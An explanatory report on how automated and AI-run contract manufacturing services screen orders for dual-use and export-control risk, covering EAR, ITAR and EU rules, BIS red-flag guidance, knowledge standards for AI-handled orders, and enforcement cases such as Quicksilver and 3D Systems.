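# How autonomous contract manufacturers should screen and refuse dual-use fabrication orders

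## What is an autonomous contract manufacturer, and what is it asked to screen?

A contract manufacturer makes things to other people's designs. The customer sends a drawing, a circuit layout or a chemical structure, and the manufacturer quotes a price, makes the item and ships it. Machine shops, circuit-board makers, 3D-printing bureaus and laboratories that synthesise chemicals or DNA to order all work this way. They are all fabrication services, which are businesses that make physical goods or run laboratory work to a customer's order. A fabrication service is autonomous when AI makes most of the decisions between order and shipment.

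Most orders are harmless. Several skilled people used to handle the rare harmful one, and any of them might have asked what it was for. Software that prices and plans a job applies only the checks its owners built into it, so an autonomous service needs explicit rules about whom to serve, what to make, when to pause and ask questions, and when to refuse.

### From upload to shipment

An engineer who needs a small aluminium clamp to hold an instrument in place draws it with computer-aided design (CAD) software and uploads the 3D model to the service's website. Protolabs, which machines, moulds and 3D-prints custom parts, describes the next steps in its annual report for 2025. Its software analyses the geometry to determine whether the factory can make the shape and at what price, then emails the customer a link to an interactive quotation. The customer adjusts the order, sees the effect on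 the price and confirms. Nearly all of the company's business comes in over the internet, so a customer may never speak to anyone.

In older shops, an estimator did this work. The estimator read the drawing, called the customer about any awkward tolerances, and could learn during the call what the part was for.

The next decision is who will make the clamp. Protolabs has its own factories and a network of outside partners in North America, Europe and Asia. For outsourced parts, its software picks the partner "within minutes". Xometry, an online marketplace for custom manufacturing, describes a similar system in its report for 2025. Its quoting engine sets a price from the part's geometry, material, tolerances and quantity, and from records of past jobs. Automated matching then offers the work to suppliers. Suppliers still have to accept the job, so a person in the chosen shop may well look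 at the drawing. How much that person knows about the buyer depends on what the platform passes on.

The next stage is programming, where a person used to look at the order longest. A computer numerical control (CNC) machine cuts metal by following a program, which a trained programmer had to write. Kahn (2025), in *Can AI help America make stuff again?*, put the time at between an hour and a half and a whole day for each part at MSP Manufacturing, an aviation supplier in Indiana. That gave the programmer time to wonder about the part while working out how to hold and cut it.

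After the cutting, an inspector measures the clamp against the drawing and a clerk packs it. The inspection has little to do with what the clamp is for. But the clerk is one of the few people in the building who see both the part and the delivery address.

None of these people was employed to guard against misuse, and any questions they asked were incidental to their skilled work. Protolabs states that, for most of its offerings, its technology eliminates most of the skilled labour once needed to quote and make a part. It is hard to know how often estimators or machinists questioned suspicious jobs, so it is uncertain how much scrutiny has been lost.

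### How much the software decides alone

In machining, the software mostly assists people. MSP uses a program from CloudNC, a London start-up, that takes a part's 3D model, runs through hundreds or thousands of ways to cut it and writes the machine's instructions. Kahn describes a part that used to take 90 minutes to program. The software took seven minutes, and a human programmer then spent another 15 minutes refining the result, so a person still studies the part, but for less time. MSP also requires operators to have produced a part unaided before they may use the software.

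CloudNC's founder wants to get to "one-click manufacturing", in which a customer goes from design to finished product in minutes or hours. Investors are still funding the attempt, with Daws (2026), in *CloudNC aims to accelerate AI supply chain machining*, reporting $20 million of new capital in September 2026. Much larger sums are going into whole factories. Hadrian (2026), an American manufacturer, announced $1.37 billion of new equity in August for what it calls highly automated factories. Highly automated is still some way short of unattended, and a funding announcement is weak evidence of how a factory runs.

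Circuit board manufacturing is similar. Space Daily's *At a 140,000-square-foot plant in Long Beach* (2026) describes a Californian plant where a former executive of the defence company Raytheon uses agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The plant makes boards for spacecraft and defence systems in weeks, when they used to take years. It has kept its engineers, and adopted AI because the Pentagon wants more hardware than the available engineers can build. A defence plant presumably also knows its customers far better than a public website does.

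3D printing is more automated than machining. Protolabs sells both through the same kind of automated quotation, but a printer doesn't need the kind of cutting program that took up MSP's programmers' time, so a person has one less occasion to study the part.

Chemistry has probably moved furthest. In 2019 MIT News reported on a system in which software suggested ways to synthesise a molecule and a robotic arm assembled the equipment to run the reactions. Chemists reviewed the suggested routes, sometimes ran their own experiments, and wrote the final recipe, because the published literature lacked the detail a machine would need to carry out the suggestions directly.

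By January 2026 much of that gap had closed, at least for simple reactions. *onepot CORE* (Tyrin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service in South San Francisco that can attempt to make any of the 3.4 billion molecules in its catalogue on demand. Its AI chemist, Phil, develops the laboratory protocols by designing experiments, running them on physical equipment, analysing the results and revising the method. When a customer picks a molecule, the service chooses a route using model predictions and in-house rules, orders the ingredients, has robots combine them, and purifies and ships the product. The fastest order took five business days. The catalogue uses only seven types of reaction, which limits what customers can order. The paper describes filters that remove highly reactive ingredients and reactions unlikely to work, but it mentions no checks for misuse or on customers.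 The company may well have both, since a chemistry paper would not necessarily describe them.

There are formal scales for this. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, set out five levels for laboratories, adapted from the levels for self-driving cars:

- Level 1: machines help with defined tasks, such as dispensing liquids.
- Level 2: software takes over at least one intellectual task, such as drafting a protocol.
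- Level 3: the system runs whole cycles of experiment and analysis, and needs a person only for anomalies. Most present self-driving laboratories are here.
- Level 4: the system also revises its hypotheses as results come in.
- Level 5: people supply only the goals and the upkeep. No laboratory had reached this level when Tobias and Wahab wrote.

The protection Level 3 offers depends on what counts as an anomaly. A jammed robot or a failed reaction counts, but a harmful order that runs perfectly does not, unless someone has written a rule that classifies it as one.

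Tobias and Wahab also describe a scheme that scores hardware and software separately, which is a more useful distinction for screening. A shop that has a machinist at every lathe but takes orders through an unmonitored website is more exposed than one with robots on every machine and a manager who reads every order, even though it looks less automated.

Services that run from upload to shipment without any human decision are very rare, and none of the companies above describes itself as one. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) cites the first systematic study of AI agents in production, which found that most run only a handful of steps before a person intervenes, and that reliability is the main obstacle to giving them more freedom. *AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor* (Panchal, November 2026) likewise recommends that machine shops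 let agents draft quotes and suggest schedules, but have people approve prices, customer commitments and quality sign-offs. However, a manager who approves a price is checking the margin and may never open the drawing. Human review helps against misuse only if the reviewer has the information needed to spot it and has been told to look for it.

### What the clamp is for

MSP makes parts for civil and military aircraft in the same workshop, using much the same skills. It makes cases and clamps that hold instruments in cockpits. It also makes switch guards, which Kahn says keep pilots from accidentally shutting down an engine or, in fighter jets, launching a missile.

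The uploaded clamp's end use is even harder to determine. Its CAD file records a shape, and the order adds a material and a quantity. The same clamp could hold an altimeter in a training aircraft, a camera on a crop-survey drone or a sensor on a military one, and even an expert couldn't tell which from the geometry. Some parts have more distinctive shapes, but much machining work consists of brackets, plates and housings, and the use of most of those is as hard to determine as the clamp's.

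An item is dual-use if it has legitimate civilian uses but can also be used in weapons or to cause other serious harm. Much of what a machine shop makes is dual-use, including the clamp, so being dual-use is not by itself a reason to refuse an order. The decision depends on the end use, the purpose the finished item will serve, and the end user, the person or organisation that will use it. The end user may not be the customer. A dealer might buy the clamp to resell, or a manufacturer might build it into a larger product to sell.

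A service therefore has to check both the order and the customer. Order screening examines what the service would be making: the design file, material, sequence, molecule or laboratory protocol. Customer screening examines who is ordering, whether they are who they say they are, and whether they have a legitimate need. If either check leaves a doubt, the service can place a hold, which pauses the order for questions or human review without refusing it.

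Screening can fail when the service accepts a harmful order (a miss) or flags a legitimate one (a false alarm). Because harmful orders are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones even when the screen is good. Xometry had 81,821 active buyers in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that each placed one order, that ten of them meant harm, and that a screen caught nine of those ten while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Staff would then have to review 827 held orders, of which 818 would be false alarms and only nine, about one in 92, would be harmful. A reviewer who has just cleared ninety innocent customers will struggle to give the next one full attention. A less sensitive screen would raise fewer false alarms but would probably miss more than one of the ten harmful orders.

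### Three kinds of wrongful order

Some goods are legal to make only for certain customers. In many countries, for example, a shop commits a crime if it machines certain firearm components for a customer who does not hold the right licence. The service has to recognise the item and then verify the customer's licence. Neither check is trivial, but both have definite answers.

Other goods are legal to make but need a government licence to export. For example, a shop may be free to deliver a clamp designed for a fighter jet to a defence contractor across town, but need a licence to send it abroad. Export rules can also cover the drawing of a part, so a networked service could break them before the part is made, because automatic routing might send the drawing to a partner in another country within minutes of the order.

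Some customers order goods that are legal to make and ship but intend to use them for harm. An ordinary clamp, for example, appears on no control list, needs no licence, and has a drawing that shows nothing suspicious. Only the circumstances of the order can reveal the problem, such as a buyer with no plausible use for the part or an explanation that does not fit the quantity. Software can match an item against a list or a customer against a register of licences, but judging whether an explanation makes sense is the task for which a service most needs a capable model or a person.

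### Oversight of a concentrated trade

Automation removes people from individual orders, but it also brings many orders into one system. Xometry describes custom manufacturing as highly fragmented and made up largely of small and medium-sized firms. Without such a system, a rule against harmful orders would have to reach each firm separately, and each would apply it in its own way. Xometry's marketplace now connects 81,821 buyers to 4,996 active suppliers, and the company advertises traceability from the first quote to final delivery. A check added to the quoting engine would cover every order that passes through it, and an auditor could examine one set of records instead of thousands.

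Scale would also help with split orders, in which a customer divides a purchase among several orders or suppliers so that no single supplier sees the whole. Five shops that each machine one piece of a device have no way to recognise it, but a platform that placed all five jobs has all the files and could compare them. Protolabs has analysed more than 18 million unique part designs since it began, so the volume of data is unlikely to prevent such comparisons.

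Even with this concentration, a customer whom one service refuses can try others. Protolabs counts thousands of machine shops, moulders and printing bureaus among its potential competitors, along with a growing number of digital brokers. A large platform's mistakes can also do more damage than a small shop's. A careless small shop affected only its own orders, whereas any customer who finds a gap in a shared screen can use it until the gap is noticed.

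## What does export-control law already require of a company that makes to order?

A customer refused by one fabrication service can take the same drawing to another, but export-control law binds both, whether they are two-person machine shops or large platforms. The law already provides some of the rules an autonomous service needs by specifying which goods need a licence, which customers are off limits, and when a seller must stop and ask questions.

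### Two American regimes and a European one

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods and many ordinary ones. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military goods on the US Munitions List. Commerce also controls some less sensitive military parts, most of them in a group of entries known as the "600 series", so a shop that machines parts for military aircraft may well have jobs under both sets of regulations.

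The shop first has to work out which regime applies, according to BIS's *Part 732*, which sets out the order in which an exporter should make its decisions. If another agency has exclusive jurisdiction over the item, the exporter follows that agency's rules and can skip the remaining steps. The ITAR are generally stricter than BIS's rules. An American company that makes goods on the munitions list has to register with the State Department even if it never exports, and it needs a licence or an exemption to send them almost anywhere, including to close allies.

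The European Union's counterpart to the EAR is its dual-use regulation of 2021 (Regulation 2021/821). All member states share one list of controlled items, but national authorities issue the licences. Most items can move between member states without a licence. Each country controls arms exports under its own law. Emailing controlled technical data out of the EU counts as an export, as it does in America.

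The regimes can overlap on a single job. The EAR still applies to American goods and data after they leave the United States. It also applies to some foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content or come directly from certain American technology. If a partner in Germany machines a part from an American drawing, the part may therefore need permission under both sets of rules before it is sent to a third country.

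### Classifying the part and its drawing

Under the EAR, an exporter's obligations depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS says they also depend on what else the recipient does. For example, an exporter may be barred from supplying a company that finances or ships goods for a weapons programme, whatever that company is buying.

The exporter first looks for the entry on the Commerce Control List that describes the item. The entry's code is the item's export classification. If the EAR cover an item but no entry describes it, it goes into a residual class called EAR99. Most of what a general machine shop makes probably belongs there, and EAR99 goods can go to most destinations without a licence.

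Exporters may classify their own goods or ask BIS, which must answer. A company that gets the classification wrong still needs any licence the goods require, so a service that uses a model to classify goods remains responsible for the model's mistakes.

Those mistakes are easy to make from a design file alone, because the classification of many parts depends partly on what they were designed for. Two clamps could look almost the same on screen but belong in different entries because one was designed for a fighter jet. The service usually doesn't know what a part was designed for, so it has to ask the customer, who usually does.

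The drawing needs a classification too. BIS defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" under the EAR corresponds to "technical data" under the ITAR. An order for one clamp therefore involves two items, the clamp and the data for making it, and they often fall under different entries.

Technical data that is already public generally falls outside the EAR. But data for producing certain firearms, frames and receivers can stay under the EAR even after publication, which matters to 3D-printing bureaus. A service should not assume that a file is uncontrolled just because the customer found it online.

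### How a quotation can be an export

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, "in any manner". Suppose a customer in Ohio uploads a controlled drawing and the service's software forwards it to a partner in Asia for a quote. This is an export, even though nobody has cut any metal and the customer may never place the order. If the drawing needed a licence for that destination and the service had none, the service has already broken the law. Automatic routing leaves no time for a compliance officer to step in, so the service has to classify the drawing before forwarding it.

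Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, which exporters call a deemed export. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 734.15* (2016), a release can include letting the person inspect something that reveals the technology, or talking about it with them. A machinist on a work visa who reads a controlled drawing may therefore have received an export. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to U.S. citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status.

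The ITAR have a similar rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 120.50*, but they determine nationality differently. As Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, the EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR count every citizenship the person holds or has held. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian under the EAR, but under the ITAR, showing that engineer a drawing is also an export to Iran. The EU regulation has no general rule of this kind, although its controls on technical assistance cover some of the same conduct.

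BIS defines a foreign person as a human being or an organisation. On the face of that definition, an AI model is neither, so its reading a drawing is not by itself a release. The risk lies in where the model runs and who can see its inputs. A server in another country may receive the file, and a support engineer abroad may be able to open the logs. The EAR exempt some transfers that stay encrypted from end to end, but a model has to read a drawing unencrypted to price it, so a service that sends drawings to an outside AI provider should probably not rely on that exemption without legal advice.

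### Destination, customer and the catch-all

Once the exporter has both classifications, it can look up the destination. The entry on the Commerce Control List gives the reasons for control, and BIS publishes a Country Chart with a column for each reason. An X in the cell for the destination means the exporter needs a licence, unless one of the EAR's licence exceptions applies. Embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea have separate rules. Software can do this lookup well if the classification and the destination are right.

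An order can still be prohibited when its cell in the Commerce Country Chart is empty. Seven of the EAR's ten general prohibitions restrict conduct, and these seven generally apply to every item under the EAR, including EAR99 goods. They include bans on dealing with people whom BIS has denied export privileges, exporting to prohibited end users or for prohibited end uses, and going ahead with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Licence exceptions generally do not authorise conduct that these seven prohibit.

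Some prohibited customers are on public lists. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies that need a licence to receive some or all items under the EAR. Working out who owns or controls an unlisted customer is much harder than checking names against a list.

Catch-all controls require a licence for an unlisted item when the seller knows of, or has been warned about, a weapons end use. An unlisted clamp, for example, needs a licence if the manufacturer knows that the customer will build it into a missile. BIS collects these controls in Part 744 of the EAR, which covers nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons and also restricts exports to military users in certain countries.

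The European catch-all gives the government a larger part in the decision. An exporter who is aware that an unlisted item is meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, must notify the national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

In the United States, the warning often comes by letter. BIS (2024) describes several kinds, with different consequences:

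- A "supplier list" letter names foreign parties that BIS believes may divert goods. The recipient has to look for red flags in any dealings with them.
- A "red flag" letter concerns one of the recipient's own customers, who may already have passed on goods illegally. The recipient has to resolve that doubt before filling another order.
- A Project Guardian request asks a company to watch for a particular party or product, suspend any such order and call the local enforcement office.
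- An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement on particular transactions. Ignoring it violates the EAR.

BIS sends red-flag letters to individual companies, so no commercial screening database will contain them all. If a compliance officer files a letter without entering it into the ordering system, the software will keep accepting the customer's orders. BIS would treat such a sale as worse than an ordinary lapse if the firm knew the flag was unresolved, because BIS itself had pointed it out.

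### The six steps and the red flags

The catch-all controls depend on knowledge, and BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* contains "Know Your Customer" guidance on how a firm should behave when it has reason for doubt. It has six steps:

1. Decide whether there are red flags, which are abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper end use, end user or destination.
2. If there are, inquire. If there are none, the firm can generally proceed on what the customer has told it.
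3. Do not self-blind. A firm must not cut off information that would reach it in the normal course of business.
4. Make sure employees know how to handle red flags, because the law can treat what an employee knows as known to the firm.
5. Reevaluate everything after the inquiry, to see whether the answers explain the red flags.
6. If concern remains, either refrain from the transaction or put the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application, and wait.

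The guidance does not change the regulations. But if a firm ignores an unexplained red flag, BIS may say it had "knowledge", which can make the sale a violation.

BIS gives a long list of examples and warns that it is not complete. The general examples fall into a few kinds, some of which an automated service can notice much more easily than others.

| Kind of red flag | Examples | What the service would need |
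|---|---|---|
| Evasive or poorly informed buyer | Is reluctant to discuss the end use; is unclear about whether the goods are for export; doesn't know how the product performs but still wants it | A conversation, or at least a question on the order form |
| Goods that do not fit the buyer or country | A small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers; a country with no electronics industry orders chip-making equipment | Information about the customer's business |
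| Quantities that make no sense | Enough parts to service a hundred military systems go to a country that has two | Knowledge of the product the part belongs to |
| Odd terms | Offers cash for something expensive that buyers normally finance; declines routine installation or training | Payment records; custom parts seldom come with installation |
| Odd delivery | Names a freight forwarder as the final destination; asks for a strange route or an out-of-the-way address | The shipping details, which the service already has |
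| Hidden end user | A distributor with no factory orders equipment that suppliers normally customise for the user | Information about the distributor's customers |

Many of these examples are old. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) dated the dozen flags then in force to the mid-1980s, when an exporter's sales staff would normally have spoken to the buyer. An online service has to ask some questions deliberately to notice the first kind of flag.

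Two more recent flags matter especially to companies that make to order. One arises when a new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a company on the Entity List, particularly if the supplier used to sell the listed company the same or a similar item. The other arises when a new customer asks for an item that the supplier designed or modified for a customer that is now on the list. In both cases BIS suspects that the new customer has taken over the listed company's work, and the supplier has to investigate before going ahead.

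The second flag seldom applies to a retailer, which sells the same product to everyone. Nearly everything a contract manufacturer makes was designed for a particular customer, so an old drawing that reappears under a new name is a useful signal. A platform that keeps its past design files could check for this automatically. The first flag takes more work to check, because an uploaded drawing doesn't show who runs the company.

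Most of the other recent additions concern advanced chips and supercomputers, and some are unsettled. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps one flag, about the ownership of foreign customers, suspended until January 10, 2027. Another flag concerns help with training AI models whose weights fall under a particular control-list entry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule of November 19, 2026 removed that entry. A service that hard-codes the list of flags needs someone to keep it up to date.

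### Sixty valve bodies

Suppose a trading company founded four months ago uploads a drawing to an American manufacturing service and orders sixty valve bodies in a corrosion-resistant alloy. It asks for delivery to a freight forwarder's warehouse in a foreign port and gives the end use as "industrial". A valve body is the outer casing through which the fluid passes. Fertiliser plants, waterworks and drug makers all use corrosion-resistant ones, but a chemical-weapons plant could use them too.

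The service has to classify the part before it reaches the six steps. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among governments to keep chemical and biological weapons from spreading, has agreed to control certain valves for chemical plants. According to a rule in the Federal Register (2009), the American entry covers casings designed for such valves, so a shop can make a listed item without making a whole valve. Valve Magazine's *Important Change Coming to Key Valve Export Category* describes a seven-year period in which export-control penalties hit the valve industry very hard.

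If these bodies meet the criteria of the entry and the destination has an X on the chart, the service needs a licence or an exception, however respectable the customer. If they don't meet the criteria and are classified as EAR99, whether the service needs a licence depends on the customer and the end use.

Step one turns up at least three red flags: the company has almost no business background, the final destination is a freight forwarder, and "industrial" is too vague an explanation. Together they oblige the service to inquire, although none is conclusive alone. New trading companies naturally have little background, and many small importers use a forwarder's warehouse because they don't have their own.

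At step two, the service places a hold and asks which plant will use the valves, in what process and in which country, and who will assemble them. Because the customer is a reseller, the service can also take the steps that Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz's *Know Your Customer Resources*, a set of training slides by BIS staff, recommends to exporters. It can tell the reseller how the product is classified and what restrictions apply, research the company using all available information, and request a certificate of end use. A certificate is only as reliable as the person who signs it, so the service should also confirm the order with the plant, using contact details it has found independently.

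Steps three and four concern how the service has set up its system. If the order form has no field for the end use because holds were costing sales, the service may have blinded itself. The software also needs a way to refer problems to someone with authority to stop production. If the customer explains the order in a chat window and the answer never reaches such a person, the service has failed at step four.

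What happens at step five depends on the answers.

*Acceptance.* The trading company names a fertiliser plant and supplies the plant's purchase order. The plant confirms the order, sixty valves is a reasonable number for the maintenance it describes, and neither company appears on a list. The forwarder is collecting several deliveries for one shipment. These answers explain all three flags, so the service can make the parts, keeping a record of what it checked and why it was satisfied.

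The hold should last longer if the trading company names a plant but the plant hasn't replied, or confirms an order for only twenty. The service doesn't yet have grounds to accuse anyone, but the flags are still unexplained, so it shouldn't start production merely because the promised delivery date is approaching.

If the company won't name the plant, or names one that has never heard of the order, the service at step six either refrains from the sale or sends BIS the facts in a licence application and waits for a decision. For an order of sixty machined parts, most services would presumably refrain. If the inquiry shows that the valves are probably for a chemical-weapons programme, the service cannot ship without a licence, even though the part is EAR99.

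Now suppose the software finds the same drawing in its archive, under the account of a company that has since gone on the Entity List. The original explanation is no longer enough, because the fertiliser plant may be real and may still be buying on behalf of the listed company. The service would have to establish how the trading company got the design and who will end up with the valves. If the trading company's technical director also used to manage the old account, both flags about successor companies are present, and an emailed explanation probably could not resolve them.

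An American delivery address would make the order less risky, because a domestic sale is not normally an export. But the service still must not sell goods it knows the buyer is about to export illegally, and one of the general red flags is a buyer who is vague about whether the goods will stay in the country.

### What counts as knowing when software takes the order

BIS defines knowledge to include both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or will occur and "an awareness of a high probability" of it. The agency can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids them. Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, explain that the standard targets wilful blindness and has no bright line. They expect BIS to use published red flags as circumstantial evidence, much as prosecutors have under American anti-bribery law,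 which uses the same definition. In one bribery case, the evidence of awareness included press reports about the defendant's business partner and the shell companies the defendant had placed between the two of them.

A service that ships a listed item without the necessary licence can face an administrative penalty even if it did so unknowingly. Knowledge matters more for unlisted goods, where the catch-all often determines whether a sale is lawful, and the answer can depend on what the seller knew.

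The rule is easy to apply in a traditional shop. If a customer tells an estimator that the parts are really for a company on the Entity List, the law can treat the firm as knowing it. If the customer tells an AI agent instead, the agent may process the message and price the job anyway, leaving the message in a log that nobody reads. Neither the definition nor the guidance addresses whether the firm then knows who the parts are for.

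There is a good argument that a company can know something even if only its software has received the information. BIS says that red flags "in information that comes to your firm" create a duty to inquire, and a message to the firm's own ordering system has surely come to the firm. The definition of a "person" includes companies, so knowledge doesn't have to belong to a human. BIS also warns that failing to set up procedures for passing employees' knowledge to responsible senior officials could count as self-blinding. It would be odd if a company could avoid that duty by replacing the employees with software.

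The opposing argument uses the same definition, which covers awareness and facts "known to a person". A model is not an employee or any other kind of person on BIS's list, and storing a sentence is not obviously the same as being aware of it. Large firms store enormous amounts of text, and if every line counted as known, a firm could be liable over facts that nobody there had noticed. That would be close to the strict liability that the knowledge requirement is meant to avoid.

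In 2004, BIS proposed basing the definition of "knowledge" on what a reasonable person in the firm's situation would conclude from the facts, and deleting the words "known to the person". Under that test, it would have mattered less whether a human had read the log. BIS presented the change as a clarification, but industry groups and other commenters objected that it was substantive, and BIS (2006) withdrew the proposal. The older definition still applies, so it would be risky to assume that a court would read the reasonable-person test into it.

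The strength of the case against the firm probably depends on what the software did with the information. If the model flagged the order as a likely diversion and an automatic rule released it anyway, the firm will struggle to deny conscious disregard. If the model processed the customer's statement but didn't flag it, the closest comparison is an employee who didn't pass on a remark, and the firm's procedures would matter a great deal. The case is weakest if two old accounts shared a technical director but no person or program had ever compared the accounts.

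The law is clearer on deliberate ignorance. BIS's example of self-blinding is a firm that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. Instructing an AI agent not to raise the subject is almost the same act, and it leaves a written record. A setting that stops the model from logging red flags, or deletes them so that no reviewer will see them, also leaves a record. BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding bad information as an aggravating factor. Deleting old conversations on a fixed schedule for privacy reasons is easier to defend, at least if someone has already dealt with the red flags in them.

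The cautious course for a service designing its system is to assume that the firm knows whatever its model has processed. But a model that speculates freely might log a minor concern about one order in fifty, and each concern would then look like an unresolved red flag. The service needs a rule for which concerns trigger a hold, and someone to resolve the ones that do.

A seller has no duty to "go behind" what the customer says unless there are red flags or a specific rule in the EAR requires it. Investigating every customer would be unworkable for small shops. Most orders for brackets and housings raise no red flags, and the service can take the customer's word for the end use.

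This rule is weak where a service learns little about its customers, because it will see few red flags. A firm that asks for the end use has to assess the answers, while a competitor with a bare upload page may be able to ship without checking. The rule against self-blinding only partly fixes this, since it covers information that arrives "in the normal course of business", and it is unclear what is normal for a shop that has never employed an estimator. A company that removes a question it used to ask looks more legally exposed than one that never asked it.

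In its 2004 proposal, BIS stated that a company making specially ordered equipment for an industry it knows well might have to inquire more thoroughly than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. BIS withdrew the proposal, so it isn't binding. The description also only partly fits contract manufacturers, because they make every part to order but from someone else's design, and often know less about the part's purpose than a distributor knows about the purpose of a catalogue pump.

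## Which orders got past manufacturers, and what rules followed?

Officials have published enough about a handful of cases to show what a manufacturer was told and what it did next. In some, honest customers warned the manufacturer that their drawings were controlled, and the manufacturer sent the drawings abroad anyway. Honest customers will answer a direct question truthfully, so the manufacturer only has to ask and then act on the answer. In other cases, the customer gave a false or incomplete account of the goods and the manufacturer accepted it. To catch a dishonest customer, the manufacturer needs evidence from someone else.

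### Drawings that went to China

Quicksilver Manufacturing offered 3D printing, injection moulding and sheet-metal work from Wilmington, North Carolina, where it shared a rented mailbox with two related companies, Rapid Cut and US Prototype. BIS's *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges*, issued on June 7, 2022, describes three jobs for unnamed American customers.

In July 2017, Quicksilver signed a non-disclosure agreement with a customer that wanted parts for a prototype satellite. The agreement required both sides to obey American export law. Five days later, the customer sent a request for a quote with controlled drawings attached. Its purchase orders prohibited Quicksilver from sending the data outside the United States without the customer's written consent and any necessary licence. The parts arrived in August with a shipping label and an invoice showing that they had come from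 China.

In March 2020, another customer sent drawings for submersible-vessel parts. Some of the drawings carried a notice that the ITAR restricted their export and that violations could bring severe criminal penalties. The invoice, a month later, listed a shipper's address in Zhongshan, China. In May 2021, Rapid Cut received drawings for a rocket's ground-support equipment. Every page had an export-control statement, and these drawings also went to China.

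A simple text search would have found the notices on the submersible and rocket drawings. The warnings BIS quotes from the satellite job were in the contract documents, so software that read only the design files might have missed them. A service needs to check the whole order, including the terms its own staff have signed.

The satellite customer's parent company reported the matter to BIS in February 2020, two and a half years after the Chinese shipping label arrived. BIS took another 28 months to act, during which both later jobs went to China. It then suspended the three companies' export privileges for 180 days without a hearing, which it can do when it believes a violation is imminent. According to BIS's *Temporary Denial Order Issued for Illegal Export* (2022), the customers had not known about or agreed to the transfers.

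BIS extended the suspension in December 2022 and again in 2023. Its *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* describes more affected customers, including some whose drawings were for firearm components. BIS also suspected that a person in China with a Rapid Cut email address had helped customers complete their orders despite the suspension. The companies replied that this person worked for a separate Chinese manufacturer, whose services Rapid Cut sold for a commission. BIS called the violations deliberate and covert, but it credited the companies' efforts to comply and narrowed the order to goods on the Commerce Control List. It was still investigating the full extent of the misconduct.

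The commission arrangement matters to platform designers because a customer who sees an American address and website may reasonably assume that the drawing will stay in America, even when the company is mainly a sales office for a factory abroad.

### A customer's warning to 3D Systems

3D Systems, a South Carolina company, owned an on-demand manufacturer called Quickparts until September 2021. Customers uploaded designs to the Quickparts website or emailed them to staff, who forwarded many of them to an office in Guangzhou that collected quotes from Chinese suppliers. Some of the designs were for spacecraft and military electronics, and the customers did not know their designs had been sent to China.

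BIS's *Order Relating to 3D Systems Corporation* sets out what happened next:

- On November 30, 2015, a customer told Quickparts that it might have broken export law by sending technology to China, and that the customer had already informed the government.
- Quickparts sent controlled designs to China on three more occasions in 2016.
- In April 2017, a BIS agent explained the rules to a director of 3D Systems, and BIS sent a warning letter the next day.
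- In February 2018, Quickparts sent another controlled design to China.

BIS charged the exports to China before the customer's warning as ordinary unlicensed exports, and the four after it as exports made with knowledge of a violation. Three of those four came before the agent's visit, when the customer's message was the only warning in BIS's account. A similar complaint sent to an AI customer service agent could therefore change a firm's legal position the day it arrives, although the law has not settled whether the firm would count as knowing about it.

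BIS also brought four charges over an email server in Germany. The server automatically copied Quickparts employees' mailboxes, including the controlled drawings attached to messages, and BIS treated each transfer as an export to Germany. A service that keeps its backups abroad could make the same mistake. The remaining charges concerned poor record-keeping and eight shipments of controlled metal powder.

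The company settled with three departments on February 27, 2023:

| Department | Sum | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | $2,777,570 | Two outside audits; a three-year loss of export privileges, suspended if the company complied |
| State | $20 million, of which $10 million was suspended for spending on compliance | An external compliance officer for at least a year; two outside audits |
| Justice | $2.27 million in restitution, and up to $2.27 million more | The second sum was due only if the company paid less than that in penalties to the other two departments |

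3D Systems admitted the conduct that Commerce had alleged. The U.S. Department of State (2023) alleged violations over a longer period, from 2012 to 2018, including releases of technical data to foreign employees. It chose not to bar the company from defence trade, partly because 3D Systems had cooperated and sold the business unit. The Justice Department's *3D Printing Company to Pay Up to $4.54 Million* (2023) notes that the settled claims were only allegations, with no finding of liability.

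In *BIS Imposes $2.77 Million Penalty On 3d Printing Company For Exports* (2023), John Sonderman, BIS's director of export enforcement, says the case would have been impossible if a defence contractor had not come forward after noticing that a quotation described parts to be made in Asia. Quicksilver's customer could have learned the same thing from a shipping label. Both customers depended on the manufacturer's paperwork, so a platform that hides its suppliers' locations for commercial reasons also removes a useful check. It would be better to tell customers where a drawing will go before sending it, while they can still object.

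### Tubes for Iraq

In 1988, two British engineering firms, Sheffield Forgemasters and Walter Somers, had orders for large steel tubes for Iraq. The buyer was linked to Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery designer based in Brussels. The firms understood that the tubes were for a petrochemical plant. In April 1990, customs officers seized the last eight at Teesport, in northern England, and identified them as sections of an enormous gun barrel. Most of the tubes had already gone to Iraq.

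The firms could have noticed that the specification was unusual for pipework and that Bull's business was artillery. Hal Miller, a member of parliament, told the House of Commons on April 18, 1990 that he had passed Walter Somers's concerns about the order to the government in 1988 and that the firm had offered to withdraw from the contract. Nicholas Ridley, the trade secretary, said the same day that both firms had asked in 1988 whether they needed licences. His department had told them they did not, based on the information it had at the time.

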